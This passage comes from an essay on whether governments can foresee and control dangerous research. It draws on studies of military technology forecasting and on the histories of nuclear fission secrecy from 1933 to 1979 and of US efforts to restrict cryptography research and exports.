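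However, these are mostly civilian inventions, and governments keep some military patents secret. A citation is also weaker evidence than an interview, because patent law may require an inventor to cite a paper they learned nothing from. Some of the chains therefore probably connect papers to inventions that would have happened anyway.

### Checking old forecasts

If some research takes twenty years to reach a weapon, it matters whether anyone can forecast weapons that far ahead. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, tested this with predictions from the 1990s about warfare in roughly 2020. Their sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholar's book, a US Army project and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements, including one that swarms of armed drones would be able to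 destroy many ground targets.

Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army then judged the statements, each rating only those in fields they knew. They counted a technology as available if someone anywhere in the world had demonstrated a qualified system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. They could also give partial credit. After Kott and Perconti settled disagreements between the raters, the average score was 0.76 out of 1.

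The forecasters did much better on information than on physical force. Predictions about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Predictions about weapons that fire at a visible target scored only 0.50, and some of them contradicted each other. One author expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft, while another expected none on aircraft or on the ground.

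Kott and Perconti mention an older study with a similar pattern. In 2002 Richard Albright reviewed forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. He found that about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. He suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling and its capabilities rising steadily in 1967, so forecasters could extend existing trends.

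The score of 0.76 is high partly because the statements were easy. One was that a tank would fire a laser-guided munition, but armies already had laser-guided artillery shells in the 1980s. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, changing "possible if research succeeds" to "will be available". This probably lowered the score, since forecasters got no credit for being cautious. Kott and Perconti did not compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that everything in development in 1995 would work by 2020, so the score does not show how much the experts' judgement added.

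### Predicting what without predicting when

Other researchers have found far lower accuracy. In a 2013 study of technology forecasts in general, cited by Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues found that 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those eleven years or more ahead. They excluded forecasts more than twenty years ahead as outliers.

The two studies are less contradictory than they seem, because Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. If a forecast made in 2000 said a technology would arrive in 2020, the technology had to arrive between 2014 and 2026. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, the forecast would have counted as a success even if the technology had arrived in 2003.

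For research control, predicting the wrong date for a weapon can be as bad as failing to predict the weapon at all. A government that correctly expects a new missile within thirty years still doesn't know whether it has time to negotiate a treaty. It may start negotiating too late, or impose a costly restriction fifteen years before it is needed and lose public support. An undated forecast is more useful for measures that a government can maintain cheaply for as long as necessary, such as watching who buys a certain material.

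Experts also disagree about technologies that already exist. When Kott and Perconti asked raters whether a tank, gun or mortar could operate unmanned, most clearly agreed, but one scored the statement zero. All the raters had decades of experience and were judging the present or very near future. Panels that judge the military potential of unfinished research have a much harder task.

### The weapons nobody thought of

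Accuracy scores cover only technologies that somebody thought to mention. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their study, and they regard a missed technology as just as serious as a false prediction. Two fractions show the difference:

accuracy = correct forecasts ÷ forecasts made

coverage = correct forecasts ÷ technologies that appeared

The forecasters were right about roughly 62 of their 81 statements, an accuracy of 0.76. If armies acquired 100 comparable technologies by 2020, the correct forecasts covered 62 per cent of them; if armies acquired 250, the share was about a quarter. Nobody has counted how many they acquired, and it is not obvious how to do so. High accuracy may be enough for a general planning which equipment to buy, but a government that wants to prevent unexpected weapons needs high coverage.

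The forecasts also began from what armies wanted. One author correctly predicted in 1996 that weapons would recognise targets automatically, but he did not have to say which research would make this possible. Someone controlling research has to reason in the opposite direction, from a project to its uses. A good forecast of a weapon may therefore give a reviewer very little help in choosing between a hundred proposals.

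Studies like Hindsight trace back from successful weapons, so they leave out the research that led to none. Suppose that a country funds 10,000 projects, of which 500 have a military purpose, and that eighteen of the military projects and two of the others lead to weapons. Someone who traces those weapons back will find that 90 per cent of the projects behind them had a military purpose. But fewer than 4 per cent of the military projects led to a weapon, as did only about one in 5,000 of the others. An official who stopped all the military projects would stop the eighteen that lead to weapons, along with 482 that do not. To stop the other two as well, the official would have to find them among 9,500 projects with no military purpose.

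The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that Hindsight had no control group of unused research. It replied that failure is hard to define, and gave the example of the Navaho missile, which never entered service but produced a great deal of technology for other projects. This is a fair reply in a study of how to manage research, but the example is troubling for anyone who wants to restrict research, because what a weapon's designers learn can evidently still be used after the weapon is cancelled.

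### How far ahead experts can see

On this evidence, experts can foresee a military use best when someone has already set out to achieve it and the application is less than about ten years away. Selective control is most likely to work in these cases, although it will miss contributions from outside the programme. Experts can often predict what sort of equipment armies will have in ten to thirty years, particularly where a technology has been improving steadily, but they are bad at predicting when it will arrive and seldom have to name the research that will lead to it. Such general predictions are more useful for input control or early talks between states than for judging individual projects. There is little reason to think that reviewers could identify the dangerous results of undirected research that is two or more decades from any use.

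These distances come almost entirely from conventional weapons and civilian inventions. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Hindsight included two nuclear warheads, but its teams had too little data to use them in every analysis. The history of particular cases is therefore still the best evidence for the weapons that governments have tried hardest to control.

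## Could nuclear fission research have been controlled in time?

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus into large pieces, usually after a neutron has struck it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, discovered it in uranium in December 1938, and six and a half years later the United States had a bomb. Hahn and Strassmann were doing undirected science, the kind whose uses experts are least able to foresee. But governments appear to have had decades of notice, because scientists had been talking about atomic explosives since before the First World War and one had taken out a secret patent.

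### Warnings without a mechanism

In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had studied radioactivity with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, described the earth as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might only be waiting for a detonator. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) credits him with the first public warning about the new science. In 1911 another chemist, William Ramsay, said that radium would make an extraordinary explosive if it released its energy as fast as gun-cotton, though there was very little radium available. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) described atomic bombs destroying the world's great cities. By 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky was certain that people would one day control atomic energy, but he could not say whether that would be soon or in a century.

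These forecasters were right that atoms held an enormous store of energy, and several were right about its use in war, but none of them knew how it would be released. According to Badash and colleagues, every optimistic forecast assumed that physicists would make a known process more efficient, and nobody expected a new one.

In 1933, no known nuclear process was a promising source of energy. That September Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who claimed to be able to use atomic energy with existing means and knowledge was "talking moonshine". The year before, two of his colleagues in Cambridge had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. If each proton carried one million electron volts, the machine used roughly six million times as much energy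 as it released.

Rutherford was right about the machines he had, and other leading physicists continued to agree with him. In 1936 the Danish theorist Niels Bohr thought practical atomic energy was becoming more remote as knowledge of nuclear reactions grew. A US government report dated January 1939, the month news of fission reached America, still classed atomic energy as "possible, but unattainable practically".

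A few people did suggest blanket control. In 1922 Francis Aston, who measured the masses of atoms, replied to a newspaper article in favour of suppressing any research that might release atomic energy. He compared such worries to apelike ancestors' complaints about cooked food. In 1927 the Bishop of Ripon jokingly proposed that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years. If every country had done so, the bomb would probably have come too late for the Second World War. But nobody in 1927 could have known that, and the ban would have had to cover most research on the atom, including work on radium, which doctors were already using to treat cancer.

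Around 1930 Rutherford privately told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on the nucleus might someday matter to Britain's defence. Badash and colleagues are unsure whether this was intuition or idle talk. Hankey could do little with the warning because Rutherford could not name an experiment to watch. In 1936 Rutherford proposed a government "Prevision Committee" to look out for discoveries whose application might harm the public, although he doubted that even imaginative scientists could usually foresee where a discovery would lead. Ministers did not set one up, though a relevant patent that it could have examined already existed.

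### Szilard's secret patent

The physicist Leo Szilard had left Germany soon after Hitler came to power. Hargittai, in *Leo Szilard*, describes him waiting at a traffic light in London in September 1933, thinking about a newspaper account of Rutherford's speech. It occurred to Szilard that if an atom absorbed one neutron and gave off two, those two could act on two more atoms, and so on. If each event causes k further events, the number after n rounds is

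kⁿ

If each fission causes two more on average (k = 2), seventy rounds give about 10²¹ fissions, enough to turn a laboratory effect into an explosion. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Whether a weapon was possible therefore depended on the number of neutrons released. Bernstein (1987) points out in *Leo Szilard* that Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction five years before the discovery of fission and twelve years before the bomb.

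Szilard filed the first of several British patent applications in the spring of 1934 and assigned the chain reaction patent to the Admiralty, which could keep it secret. Hargittai dates the transfer to 1934, while Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts it in 1936. Accounts of its purpose also differ. Hargittai thinks Szilard wanted to keep the idea from the public, but the historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard was trying to get British officials to pay for experiments. Grace later wrote a study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from artificial intelligence. According to *New report*, MIRI's announcement of her 2015 study, she concluded that the patent's purpose is unclear and that it neither kept the technology secret nor attracted the military. The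 announcement cautions that nobody had separately vetted her conclusions.

Wellerstein, who calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary", thinks the officials had good reason to ignore his patent. Szilard claimed in it that if a reaction took in one neutron and gave out more, it could sustain itself and release a great deal of energy, but nobody knew of such a reaction. He was not thinking of fission, and he mistakenly believed that the metal beryllium might work.

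In 1934, Szilard came closer than anyone else to foreseeing the atomic bomb in specific terms. He knew what the weapon would be and how its energy would multiply. But he did not know which experiment would reveal the reaction it needed, so an official who read his patent would have had no reason to send anyone to Hahn's laboratory.

The idea was also less secret than the patent. In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau remarked that a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons would solve the problem. The following year Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions in his Nobel speech. Ord counts only Szilard and Landau as having realised the possibility before fission was discovered. But John Dunning, a physicist at Columbia University, wrote in his notebook in January 1939 that he had been considering a self-sustaining neutron reaction since 1932–35. He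 wrote this just after confirming fission, so he may have overstated how early he had the idea, but several people were evidently thinking along similar lines.

At the end of 1938 Szilard gave up looking for an element that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The elements he favoured had failed, and he wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction. Hahn and Strassmann had just found the reaction he needed, the fission of uranium. A month later Szilard cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

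### Four years of unrecognised fission

From 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced fission without realising it. They thought they had made elements heavier than uranium, and Fermi's 1938 Nobel Prize was partly for this supposed discovery. In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might be breaking into large pieces, but she offered no proof and few people took notice. Over the next few years chemists in Berlin and Paris tried to identify as many as sixteen radioactive products.

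Physicists had reasonable grounds for missing fission. In four decades of experiments, they had seen nuclei lose only small fragments, and none was ready to believe that a nucleus could break in half. When Otto Frisch explained fission to Bohr in January 1939, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

This mistake probably delayed the bomb more than any policy did. If Fermi's group had recognised fission in 1934, and a bomb had then taken as long to build as it did in the United States, it would have been ready in about 1941. Work in peacetime would surely have been slower, but Germany would have had four more years to consider building a bomb. Hargittai reports that Szilard was later glad he had not begun his search in Britain, because success might have given Germany the bomb first.

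### From a laboratory to three governments

Hahn published his results in January 1939, despite his worries about the Nazi regime. Bohr heard the news from Frisch on 3 January and tried to keep it quiet on the way to the United States, but only so that European colleagues would get the credit. The news slipped out at Princeton on 16 January. On 26 January Bohr and Fermi announced the discovery at a physics conference in Washington.

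Once physicists knew about fission, they quickly thought of the chain reaction. Ord writes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each had the idea independently within about a week. Oppenheimer, then at Berkeley, had first "proved" that fission was impossible, but soon after seeing the evidence he was talking about bombs. But Frisch, who gave fission its name, at first thought that the existence of uranium deposits ruled out a chain reaction.

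Dunning's group at Columbia agreed to keep the news "rigorously quiet" because of its international implications, but he recorded this on 27 January, a day after the announcement in Washington. Fission itself could no longer be a secret, though physicists could still withhold the number of neutrons it released.

Szilard, now in New York, set out to organise this. Around 1 February he asked Fermi not to publish on chain reactions. Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction too unlikely to justify breaking with the openness of science. In March, when experiments showed that fission did release neutrons, Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller persuaded him to reconsider. As a compromise, authors would send papers to the journal *Physical Review* to establish the date of discovery, but ask the editor to delay printing them. Szilard won over Bohr and the journal's editor, as well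 as the groups at Columbia and the Carnegie Institution in Washington and leading physicists in Britain.

Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to withhold its results. It reported in *Nature* on 18 March that fission released neutrons, and on 22 April that it released about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The correct figure is about 2.5, but either was large enough to make a chain reaction plausible. The Americans had already lifted their own ban on publication after hearing that the first French paper was on its way, because they saw no point in being silent alone.

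Governments reacted to the second paper within days. Two physical chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office on 24 April to suggest that fission could be used to make an explosive. On 26 April a British minister asked colleagues to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could. On 29 April, officials and scientists in Berlin decided to collect Germany's uranium stocks, and the German army soon had its own fission project. The Soviet physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that the discovery meant a bomb could destroy a city.

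### How much warning was there?

The warning time for fission is probably best counted from the Washington conference, and it ends with the French paper of 22 April.

| Date in 1939 | Event | Days since the conference |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Bohr and Fermi announce fission in Washington | 0 |
| 11 February | An American magazine mentions explosives in an article on fission, apparently a first in print | 16 |
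| 18 March | The Paris team reports that fission releases neutrons | 51 |
| 22 April | The Paris team publishes the number of neutrons | 86 |
| 29 April | German officials and scientists meet in Berlin | 93 |
| 21 October | A US government committee on uranium first meets | 268 |

The warning time was therefore 86 days. It was more than five and a half years if counted from Szilard's idea in September 1933, but hardly anyone found that idea credible then, and Szilard himself had abandoned it.

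By comparison, the physicists took about seventeen months to arrange effective secrecy. Szilard began trying in February 1939, and American self-censorship worked properly only from mid-1940. The historian Spencer Weart likewise found that it was not fairly complete until more than a year after the first attempt. Governments acted much faster after the April paper, but their aim was to get uranium for themselves.

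The knowledge a country needed to start a project spread in those 86 days. Learning how to finish one took years longer, and most of that knowledge came from the projects themselves. A government had far more time to control materials and factories than to control ideas.

Some of the evidence suggests that control of the ideas failed narrowly. Szilard had persuaded nearly everyone who mattered in three countries, but Joliot-Curie's laboratory in France undid the agreement by publishing. Its paper led directly to the meeting in Berlin, and Grace concludes that the paper caused several powers to start weapons programmes. If Joliot-Curie had waited a little over four more months, until September, the outbreak of war would have made secrecy much easier to enforce in Britain and France.

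But Germany did not depend on the French measurements for long. Germans had discovered fission and had uranium and neutron sources, and the group in New York measured the neutrons at about the same time as the French. In June the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published a paper on using nuclear energy that calculated how violently uranium might explode. He drew on research from around the world, so censorship might have slowed him, but a German laboratory could probably have measured the neutrons itself within months. Coordination among the Allies' physicists could have delayed Germany by about that long, and Ord considers the chain reaction very easy to discover once fission was known.

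Szilard wanted to steer the research towards countries he trusted, not to stop it. He continued his own experiments, filed another patent application and asked friends for money to rent radium. In August he drafted the letter that Einstein signed to warn President Roosevelt. Even if Szilard had succeeded completely, the world would still have had a bomb.

Before 1939, selective control was impossible because nobody could have said which experiments to restrict. A worldwide ban on nuclear physics might have worked, but governments had no strong reason to accept one. In early 1939, better coordination could have delayed the German nuclear project somewhat, but it is much harder to see how it could have stopped every country from pursuing an atomic bomb.

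### Why physicists thought little about consequences

The possibility of a fission bomb was discussed publicly in 1939. Newspapers speculated about it, physicists at a public meeting in April debated whether experiments might blow up miles of countryside, and a mathematical biophysicist in Chicago wrote a short story about cities destroyed by fission. Polanyi and Russell could think of no use for relativity in January 1945, though a careful newspaper reader might have known of one. Yet Badash and colleagues found no record that anyone at the April meeting raised a moral objection.

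They attribute this mainly to how distant the weapon seemed. In April Bohr argued that building one would take a country's entire efforts. Many physicists thought that if anyone built one, it would be the next generation. Some saw their research as a way to prove that a bomb could not work, so they could carry on without deciding whether to build one.

Fear of Germany also made abstaining from fission research look pointless or dangerous. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow wrote just before the war that there was "no ethical problem", because every large laboratory would get the same results and America had better get them first. He held this view even though he was pessimistic about what people would do with a nuclear weapon.

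The profession had few habits or institutions for dealing with the question. Nobody had held scientists responsible for harmful uses of basic research, and scientific societies avoided public controversies. The British movement for socially responsible science, to which Bernal belonged, wanted more applications of science. Badash and colleagues name physicists who refused to work on the bomb, but none of their examples is from 1939, and most are from 1942 or later.

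This account is persuasive about morals, but many physicists saw within weeks that fission might lead to a bomb. They were slow to act because they were much less sure that it would matter in their own war. Rudolf Peierls, a German physicist working in Birmingham, hesitated in June 1939 before publishing a paper on the conditions for a chain reaction. He went ahead after convincing himself that ordinary uranium was very unlikely to sustain one. In early 1940 he and Frisch calculated that a bomb would need far less of the rare form of uranium than others had thought, and they sent the result to the British government in secret. They had known all along that a bomb might be possible, but they now thought it was more practical.

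### What secrecy kept and what it gave away

The 1939 campaign collapsed, but it left American physicists in the habit of asking whether a paper was safe to publish. Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement of how well graphite worked in a reactor. German scientists had got this measurement wrong and relied instead on heavy water, a scarce liquid from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

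Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably forced Germany into this weakness. But he notes that Soviet scientists published an accurate figure for graphite in *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed, so they might also have overlooked Fermi's result if he had published it.

In May 1940 the Princeton physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper explaining how a reactor might produce a new explosive element, later called plutonium. Szilard asked him to delay publication, and Turner agreed. German physicists worked out the same idea in July, but the Soviet Union learned of it only in 1943, from spies. The delay therefore gained about two months against Germany and nearly three years against the Soviet Union. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have made little difference, because Germany fell far behind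 for other reasons.

Secrecy also revealed information, because a pattern of missing papers showed more than any single missing paper would have. According to Ord, Soviet scientists inferred in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals. In the more familiar version, the physicist Georgy Flerov made this inference in 1942.

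The Americans made a similar mistake after the war. On 12 August 1945 they released an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the account to define what scientists could discuss. The first version included a sentence about a problem in running reactors that the government had meant to keep secret, and the second version left it out. Ord reports that Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and noticed the omission. If the sentence had stayed in, they might not have realised how important it was.

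The Smyth Report otherwise contained relatively little that was new to the Soviet Union, because Soviet spies had already supplied thousands of pages. Historians often estimate that the spying sped up the first Soviet bomb by one or two years, to 1949.

Perhaps the most valuable secret was simply that a bomb could be built. Suppose that a government thinks a bomb would be worth V, that a programme would cost C, and that there is a probability p that it will succeed. If the government cares only about the expected return, it should go ahead when

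pV > C

If V is 10, C is 2 and p is 0.1, the programme is a bad bet. Once another country has exploded a bomb, p rises to nearly 1 and the same programme looks like a very good bet.

Governments were uncertain about the feasibility and cost of a bomb. British scientists estimated in 1941 that a plant to make enough uranium for ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times as much. The United States spent about $15 million in the three years before it fully committed to the project, and about $1.8 billion in the three years after. The Soviet Union expanded its own programme in 1942, when intelligence suggested that other countries were building a bomb, and again straight after Hiroshima. Censorship could not have prevented the second expansion, because the bombing had already shown that such a weapon worked.

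### Secret from birth

Wellerstein told Grace that the people who built the wartime secrecy system expected most of it to end soon after the war. In September 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, warned President Truman that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. He favoured international control of atomic energy. The United States proposed this the next year in the Baruch Plan, but the plan failed and the secrecy became permanent.

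Wartime censorship of the American press had been voluntary. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, made secrecy compulsory for "restricted data", which meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. Normally an official has to decide that a document is secret, but restricted data was secret from the moment it came into existence until the new Atomic Energy Commission released it, so lawyers call it "born secret". The Act made no exception for data that someone worked out alone from public sources.

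Such a law imposes blanket control over information, and Congress could write it only because it already knew which field was dangerous. To write a similar law in 1938, Congress would have had to describe fission before anyone had discovered it.

The rule also had drawbacks. It ended most atomic cooperation with Britain, which built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. In 1954 Congress loosened the Act so that American companies could develop nuclear power.

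The main courtroom test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no security clearance and relied on published material and interviews. He wanted to show that official secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The government argued that the article contained restricted data even if its separate facts were public. In March, Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish, fearing that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war.

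The order held for about six months, until a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue. As in 1939, secrecy ended when someone outside the arrangement decided to publish. But the law remains in force, and the case ended before an appeals court could decide whether the Constitution allows the government to censor information that private citizens work out for themselves.

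## What happened when governments tried to control cryptography research?

Scientists and novelists had talked about atomic explosives for decades before fission was discovered, but hardly anyone gave similar warnings about number theory, the branch of mathematics that studies whole numbers, especially primes. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that it seemed very unlikely anyone would for many years. Skovsmose explains in *Hardy's deep sigh* that Hardy thought "real" mathematics had no useful applications and so could do no harm.

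In 1940, Hardy predicted that relativity and number theory were unlikely to have military uses for many years. He was proved wrong about relativity within five years. His prediction about number theory held until 1973, when a mathematician at a British intelligence agency used primes to design a new kind of cipher. Thirty-three years arguably counts as "many", so that forecast was better than it looks, but it would have misled anyone planning further ahead.

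Armies rely on ciphers, and US export law classed them as munitions for decades, even though they do not kill people. When university researchers began studying cryptography in the 1970s, the agencies that wanted to restrain them already knew much of what there was to find, whereas no government had such advance knowledge of fission in 1938.

### How factoring hides a message

With older ciphers, the sender and receiver had to share a secret key in advance. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that handling all these keys in the 1960s "was a headache for the armed forces". Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps private a second key that decrypts it. The best-known version is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute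 of Technology (MIT).

In RSA, the receiver picks two primes, P and Q, and publishes their product N along with a number e. The receiver also works out a private number d, chosen so that d × e leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (P − 1)(Q − 1). The sender turns a message M into a ciphertext C, and the receiver turns it back:

C = the remainder of Mᵉ ÷ N

M = the remainder of Cᵈ ÷ N

Suppose P is 3 and Q is 11, so N is 33 and (P − 1)(Q − 1) is 20. If e is 3, then d can be 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver calculates 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.

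An eavesdropper can see 33, 3 and 31, but needs the 20 to work out d, and has to split 33 into 3 and 11 to find the 20. That is easy with 33, but nobody knows how to do it in a useful time on an ordinary computer when the primes are hundreds of digits long. Cocks (1973) estimated in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* that the work of encrypting grows roughly as the square or cube of log N, while the work of factoring N grows at least as fast as its fourth root. If N has 200 digits, encrypting takes at most about 10⁸ steps, compared with about 10⁵⁰ for factoring. Mathematicians have since found faster ways to factor, so users choose longer numbers, but factoring still takes far more work than encrypting.

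### The same discovery, twice

James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Like everyone else, he assumed that secure communication required a shared secret, until he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone. It proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line to mask the speaker's voice, then subtract the noise. One night in bed, Ellis realised that something similar might work for written ciphers, and he proved in a few minutes that it was possible in theory. He circulated the proof inside the agency in January 1970.

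Ellis thought he was too weak in number theory to make the idea practical. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, essentially RSA, and Malcolm Williamson soon added a different one. GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, on Schneier on Security, reports that outside experts accepted GCHQ's claim to have been first.

Like most of the innovations in Project Hindsight, number theory therefore got its military use because someone with a defence problem went looking for a solution. The theorem that makes RSA work was about two hundred years old by then, so even if a government in Hardy's day had foreseen the cipher and banned further research on primes, the ban would have come too late.

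Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, had no access to classified work. In June 1976 they described the principle of public-key cryptography at a conference, but did not yet have a practical method. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history written for the US National Security Agency (NSA), Ellis wrote in a classified paper in July that the two had little idea how to get any further, but a month later they had worked it out. Their paper "New Directions in Cryptography" came out that November, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had developed RSA by the following April.

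The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had an even better chance to stop RSA. It reviewed applications to the National Science Foundation for cryptography grants, including one from Rivest. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The NSA was unusually well placed to control research selectively, because its reviewers were among the best cryptographers in the world and their closest ally had already invented what they needed to look for. They probably missed it because Rivest did not yet know what he would find, so he could not have put it in his application.

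In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA, and the inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. They received 7,000 requests. If the warning time began with Cocks's note, it lasted about three years and nine months, against 86 days for fission. But only people with security clearances knew it had begun. An agency that asked for a law in those years would have had to explain why it suddenly needed one, and might have prompted outsiders to look for the answer.

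### From a warning letter to voluntary review

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference where Hellman's group would speak. Meyer warned that the IEEE and its authors might be breaking arms export law. He gave only his home address, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research, and that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

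Hellman had already asked NSA staff which topics to avoid, so that he would not interfere with the agency's work. They refused to tell him, which made sense because the answer would have revealed the agency's interests. But the refusal left Hellman with no rule to follow, even though he was willing to cooperate.

Stanford's lawyer thought the group could legally publish. He also told Hellman that if a court found him guilty, the university could not go to jail for him. The lawyer thought a long court case would be harder on a student than on a professor, so at the conference in October, Hellman presented his students' papers himself while they stood on the stage. The government took no action.

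The government did order two inventions kept secret. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, without giving a reason or an end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests in the press, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' that October. Szilard's patent had stayed secret much longer, but he had offered it to the Admiralty himself.

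Inman then sought a law like the one that made atomic data secret from the moment it was created. The NSA's history describes his bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom. He turned to voluntary measures, and in 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review of papers but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed.

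Under the system they recommended, authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would suggest changes, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or follow the advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, partly because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

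By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It objected to two, and in both cases everyone involved accepted the solution. Wallerstein, who reported these figures to the National Academies, left open whether the system could work in other fields, but he pointed out that cryptography was unusual because it had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject thoroughly. In other fields, he wrote, the government would find it far harder to judge how a single paper might affect national security.

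Accounts differ on how long the review lasted. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect after sixteen years, with only a few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to research. Inman told Stanford Magazine that it "fell apart" after about a decade as uses of cryptography multiplied. Both accounts could be true if the procedure still existed but fewer and fewer authors used it.

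The system did little to address the NSA's main worry, a "blockbuster" paper that changed the whole field. A researcher with a result like RSA could have mailed out thousands of copies before the agency finished reading the paper.

The agency also tried to influence who paid for research. In 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation that publishing the results of research newly proposed by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and the NSA offered to discuss funding the work itself. Adleman feared that NSA funding would make his work secret. The foundation gave him the grant, but required that if any results might need classification, he hold them back for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the clause and negotiated different wording before Rivest accepted his grant.

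### Controlling products instead of papers

The government had more success controlling cryptographic products than research. Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that officials soon saw they could still control the use of cryptography even if they could not control research. Their explanation of how the rules worked is convincing, although neither was neutral. Diffie had opposed the government in the dispute from the start, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that wanted freer exports.

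Because cryptography was on the munitions list, an exporter needed a separate licence for each sale, naming the product and the final customer. Approval could take weeks or months, and software companies that sold through shops often did not know who their final customers were. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and did not want to pay for two versions of a product or tell foreign buyers that theirs was the worse one, so it often sold the weaker, exportable version at home too. The export rule therefore limited what Americans could buy, although Congress had never restricted encryption inside the country.

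In 1992 the NSA agreed to faster approval for some products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in a month or so. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years to try every 56-bit key. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data, used 56-bit keys.

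The NSA had also helped to set that key length. Declassified documents show that it asked IBM, which designed the DES, for a 48-bit key and settled for 56 bits, although Inman had publicly denied in 1979 that the agency had tampered with the standard. Other changes the NSA suggested seem to have strengthened the DES by protecting it against an attack that few outsiders knew about.

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, a more ambitious attempt to steer the technology. The chip would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key, but federal agencies would hold copies of the keys so that police could listen in. The plan was partly a response to AT&T, which was about to sell an encrypted telephone to the public. Almost all the written comments opposed the proposal, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. Few buyers wanted the chip.

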